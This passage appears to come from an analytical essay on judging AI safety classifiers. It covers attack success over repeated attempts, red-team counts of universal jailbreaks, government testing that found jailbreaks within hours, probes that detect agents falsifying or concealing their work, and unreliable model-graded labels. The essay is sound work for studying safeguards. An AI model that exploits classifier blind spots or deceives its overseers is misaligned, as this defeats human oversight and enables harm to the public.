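| Overall recall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Overall recall if misses were independent | 98.7% | 94.9% |

On this reading, the system misses about four times as many conversations as it would if the misses were independent. In cybersecurity, screening prompts adds less than one percentage point to what screening output achieves. This is a reason to measure the whole system's recall, as OpenAI did here, instead of multiplying figures for its parts.

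### Repeated attempts

A recall of 95% is an average over the requests in a test set. If a user makes n attempts and each has an independent probability m of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempts, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

| Miss rate | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
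| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 20 attempts, the miss rate would have to be about 0.26%, which means a recall above 99.7%.

Real attempts are not independent. If a classifier always blocks a particular request, sending it 20 times achieves nothing, but someone who finds a request that the classifier always misses can use it every time. Pai's formula for the taxiing aircraft adds up the model's errors, weighted by how often each input occurs. That average is weak evidence here because an attacker chooses the inputs and can put all the weight on the ones the classifier gets wrong, whereas an airport's weather and signs determine which images the aircraft's camera records.

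Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers show the size of this effect. On a general set of severe biological requests, OpenAI rated 94.3% of the model's responses as safe. On severe biological requests that automated attackers had written to defeat earlier models, the model refused only 10.3%. OpenAI warns that the second figure does not estimate behaviour in ordinary use, but a determined attacker would care more about it than about the first. GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of the same attacks, although the comparison favours it because the attacks were designed to beat its predecessors.

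OpenAI uses a stricter score for attackers who can adapt to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attacker's n attempts. This score fits the threat better than average recall, but it still depends on the test attackers' skill.

The developer can also respond between attempts. If a company bans an account after five blocked requests, a user with a 5% chance of success per attempt has only a 23% chance of getting an answer before the ban, though the user may be able to open another account. OpenAI argues that a single dangerous answer would rarely be enough, because an attacker would need help with many steps. At 5% per attempt, getting ten answers would take 200 attempts on average, and the 190 blocked ones would give the company many chances to notice.

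The argument fails if one method works for nearly every request. Researchers call such methods universal jailbreaks, and both companies focus on finding them before attackers do.

### Counting successful attacks

To find universal jailbreaks, developers hire people to attack their systems, which is called red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues asked participants to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked for more than five of the eight, and divided the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries that the participants had sent:

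| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |

The rate roughly halved, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally robust and each query had the same chance of revealing a vulnerability, the single classifier would still do at least this well about one time in four. Dividing by the number of queries is also questionable, because extra hopeless queries lower the rate without making the system any safer. The time taken to find a vulnerability is arguably closer to what a developer wants to know. Participants found four methods that got the previous generation to answer all eight questions, after 27 hours of work on average. They found only one such method for the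 single classifier, and it took 100 hours.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using substantial effort and automated tools. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, participants also found none for the final system, which adds further classifiers. The zero-failure formula doesn't give an error rate here, because the attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. The result is evidence about how much effort an attack takes for attackers with similar skills and tools.

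The UK government's AI Security Institute tests OpenAI's safeguards with much more information than an ordinary attacker has. According to OpenAI, the institute could read the safety monitors' reasoning, use non-public prototypes and switch off selected protections. The institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT agent over four rounds of testing, and OpenAI reports that it patched them all.

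The results for GPT-5.6 were less reassuring. In every round of testing up to the publication of the system card, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it received, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Nobody could have predicted this from the recall of 80.6% alone, because an attacker might be able to systematically exploit the misses of a classifier with higher recall but not those of one with lower recall.

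Developers can also measure how much an attack achieves. OpenAI applied the best universal jailbreak from its automated search to a set of cybersecurity tasks. The model completed 83.0% of the tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the safeguards on, and 0% after further fixes. The 0% applies only to this jailbreak, which the fixes were meant to stop. Task completion is more informative than recall per message because the tasks can involve hundreds of steps, which gives the system many chances to intervene.

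A trial with novices came closer to measuring harm. People with scientific training outside biosafety took quizzes about two dangerous biological agents, with and without ChatGPT agent. Average scores were 50.5% with it and 44.7% without it on one quiz, and 36.9% and 37.8% on the other. OpenAI designed the study to detect a large benefit and did not find one, but a smaller benefit remains possible. On the first quiz, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 points lower with ChatGPT agent to 15 points higher. The trial also can't show whether the safeguards worked or the model would have been little help without them.

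### Probes for deception

Some classifiers read a model's internal activity instead of its text. As a language model processes each word or part of a word, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues use a probe as the first stage of their final system. In training, they average its raw scores over neighbouring words so that one odd word does not cause a whole exchange to be flagged.

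*AgentDecept* (2026) tests whether probes can detect deception by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One probe is designed to detect falsification. The researchers ran a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on records of tasks performed by Google's Gemini and applied the probe to the smaller model's activations.

| | Falsification | Falsification, concealment or equivocation |
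|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.979 | 0.943 |
| Recall at a 2% false positive rate | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | 18.9% | not given |

The falsification probe has an AUROC of 0.979, but it misses four out of five deceptive records at a 1% false positive rate. AUROC measures the area under the whole curve, so it is a poor guide to recall at such a low false positive rate, as it was for the two screening classifiers that shared an AUROC of 0.90.

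*AgentDecept* concludes that the activations contain a detectable signal and that probes can complement other evidence when people audit an agent's behaviour. It also warns that a high AUROC does not ensure high recall when few false alarms are acceptable. These conclusions are fair, and they rule out using this probe as the only safeguard against deception.

The false positive rate is also less strict than it looks, because it is measured per turn (one step of a task), while recall is measured per record. If an alarm on any turn flags the whole record, and false alarms are independent, an honest 20-turn record has an 18% chance of being flagged at a 1% false positive rate.

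The recall figures are probably imprecise. The smallest test that could give recalls of both 18.9% and 56.8% has 37 deceptive records, with 7 detected in one case and 21 in the other. If the test was that size, the 95% interval for the lower figure runs from roughly 8% to 35%. The experiment also does not show that a probe could detect deceptive intent inside Gemini itself, because the activations come from a second model reading Gemini's record.

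### Labels made by other models

Expert labels are slow and expensive to get, so developers often use another model to judge which answers are correct. The labels for OpenAI's topical classifier were synthetic, and SecureBio's test used a jury of models to determine which partial refusals counted. In the red-teaming of Anthropic's classifiers, language models wrote a list of criteria for each dangerous question and checked the answers against it. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unguarded model.

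Errors by the grading model can considerably distort the count of vulnerabilities. Suppose the grader labels 80% of harmful answers correctly, its errors are independent, and it never labels a harmless answer as harmful. An attack that truly succeeds on six of the eight questions counts as high-risk only if the grader labels all six correctly, which has a probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%. An attack that succeeds on all eight would count as high-risk about 80% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues use several grading calls for each answer, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones.

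Grading errors can also make a system look worse than it is. In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent asked the user for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that required it. The company notes that many of the apparent failures were errors in the evaluation and that the true rate is higher.

Better models make scores harder to interpret, because an answer that disagrees with the labels may be correct. OpenAI retired a test in which models designed DNA sequences and another program, BPNet, predicted how well certain proteins would bind to them. A high score would have shown only that BPNet predicted binding, not that the proteins would actually bind. OpenAI expected real improvement to become harder to distinguish from imitation of BPNet's mistakes. The same problem can arise when a guard classifier is trained and tested on labels from one model.

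A developer can reduce the problem by having experts relabel a random sample of the test cases, including cases where the classifier and the labelling model gave the same label. Experts who check only the disagreements will miss every dangerous request that both models labelled harmless.

### Tasks without an agreed right answer

Experts sometimes disagree. Many biological techniques are useful for both vaccines and weapons, and OpenAI acknowledges that its policy on requests about them can conflict with expert opinion because experts do not fully agree. Suppose two biologists label the same 1,000 borderline requests and disagree on 150 of them. A classifier that matches the first biologist on every request will agree with the second only 85% of the time. A developer who reports 85% agreement should also report how often the experts agree with each other.

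Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often argue by comparison, showing that a new system is no worse than an existing one, or rely on proxies such as expert consensus, simulated games and risk scores. In their view, this weakens the deductive structure of a traditional safety case, in which engineers test a system against a fixed specification. The argument becomes inductive, so the evidence makes the claim more likely but doesn't prove it.

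One of their examples is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. There may be no single correct score for a bid, but an agency can compare the system's rankings with those of human panels. If two panels choose the same winner for 80% of contracts, and the system also picks the same winner as each panel 80% of the time, the agency has some evidence that the system is no less consistent than a panel. The agency still does not know whether the panels choose well. Lee and colleagues note that the existing human or automated systems used in such comparisons have often not been formally certified themselves.

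A comparison can also become outdated if the model changes. Many organisations build on a language model that another company maintains, and Lee and colleagues point out that the supplier may change the model outside those organisations' control. If the supplier updates the model after the agency's test, the 80% agreement will have been measured on an outdated version.

Comparing a guard classifier's misses with those of the previous system to judge risk assumes that a miss does equal harm in both. GPT-6 Astra let through half as many of SecureBio's harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But Astra is the first model that OpenAI places at its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In cybersecurity, a missed request could therefore do more harm with Astra than with Sol, and the overall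 risk could be greater even with half as many misses.
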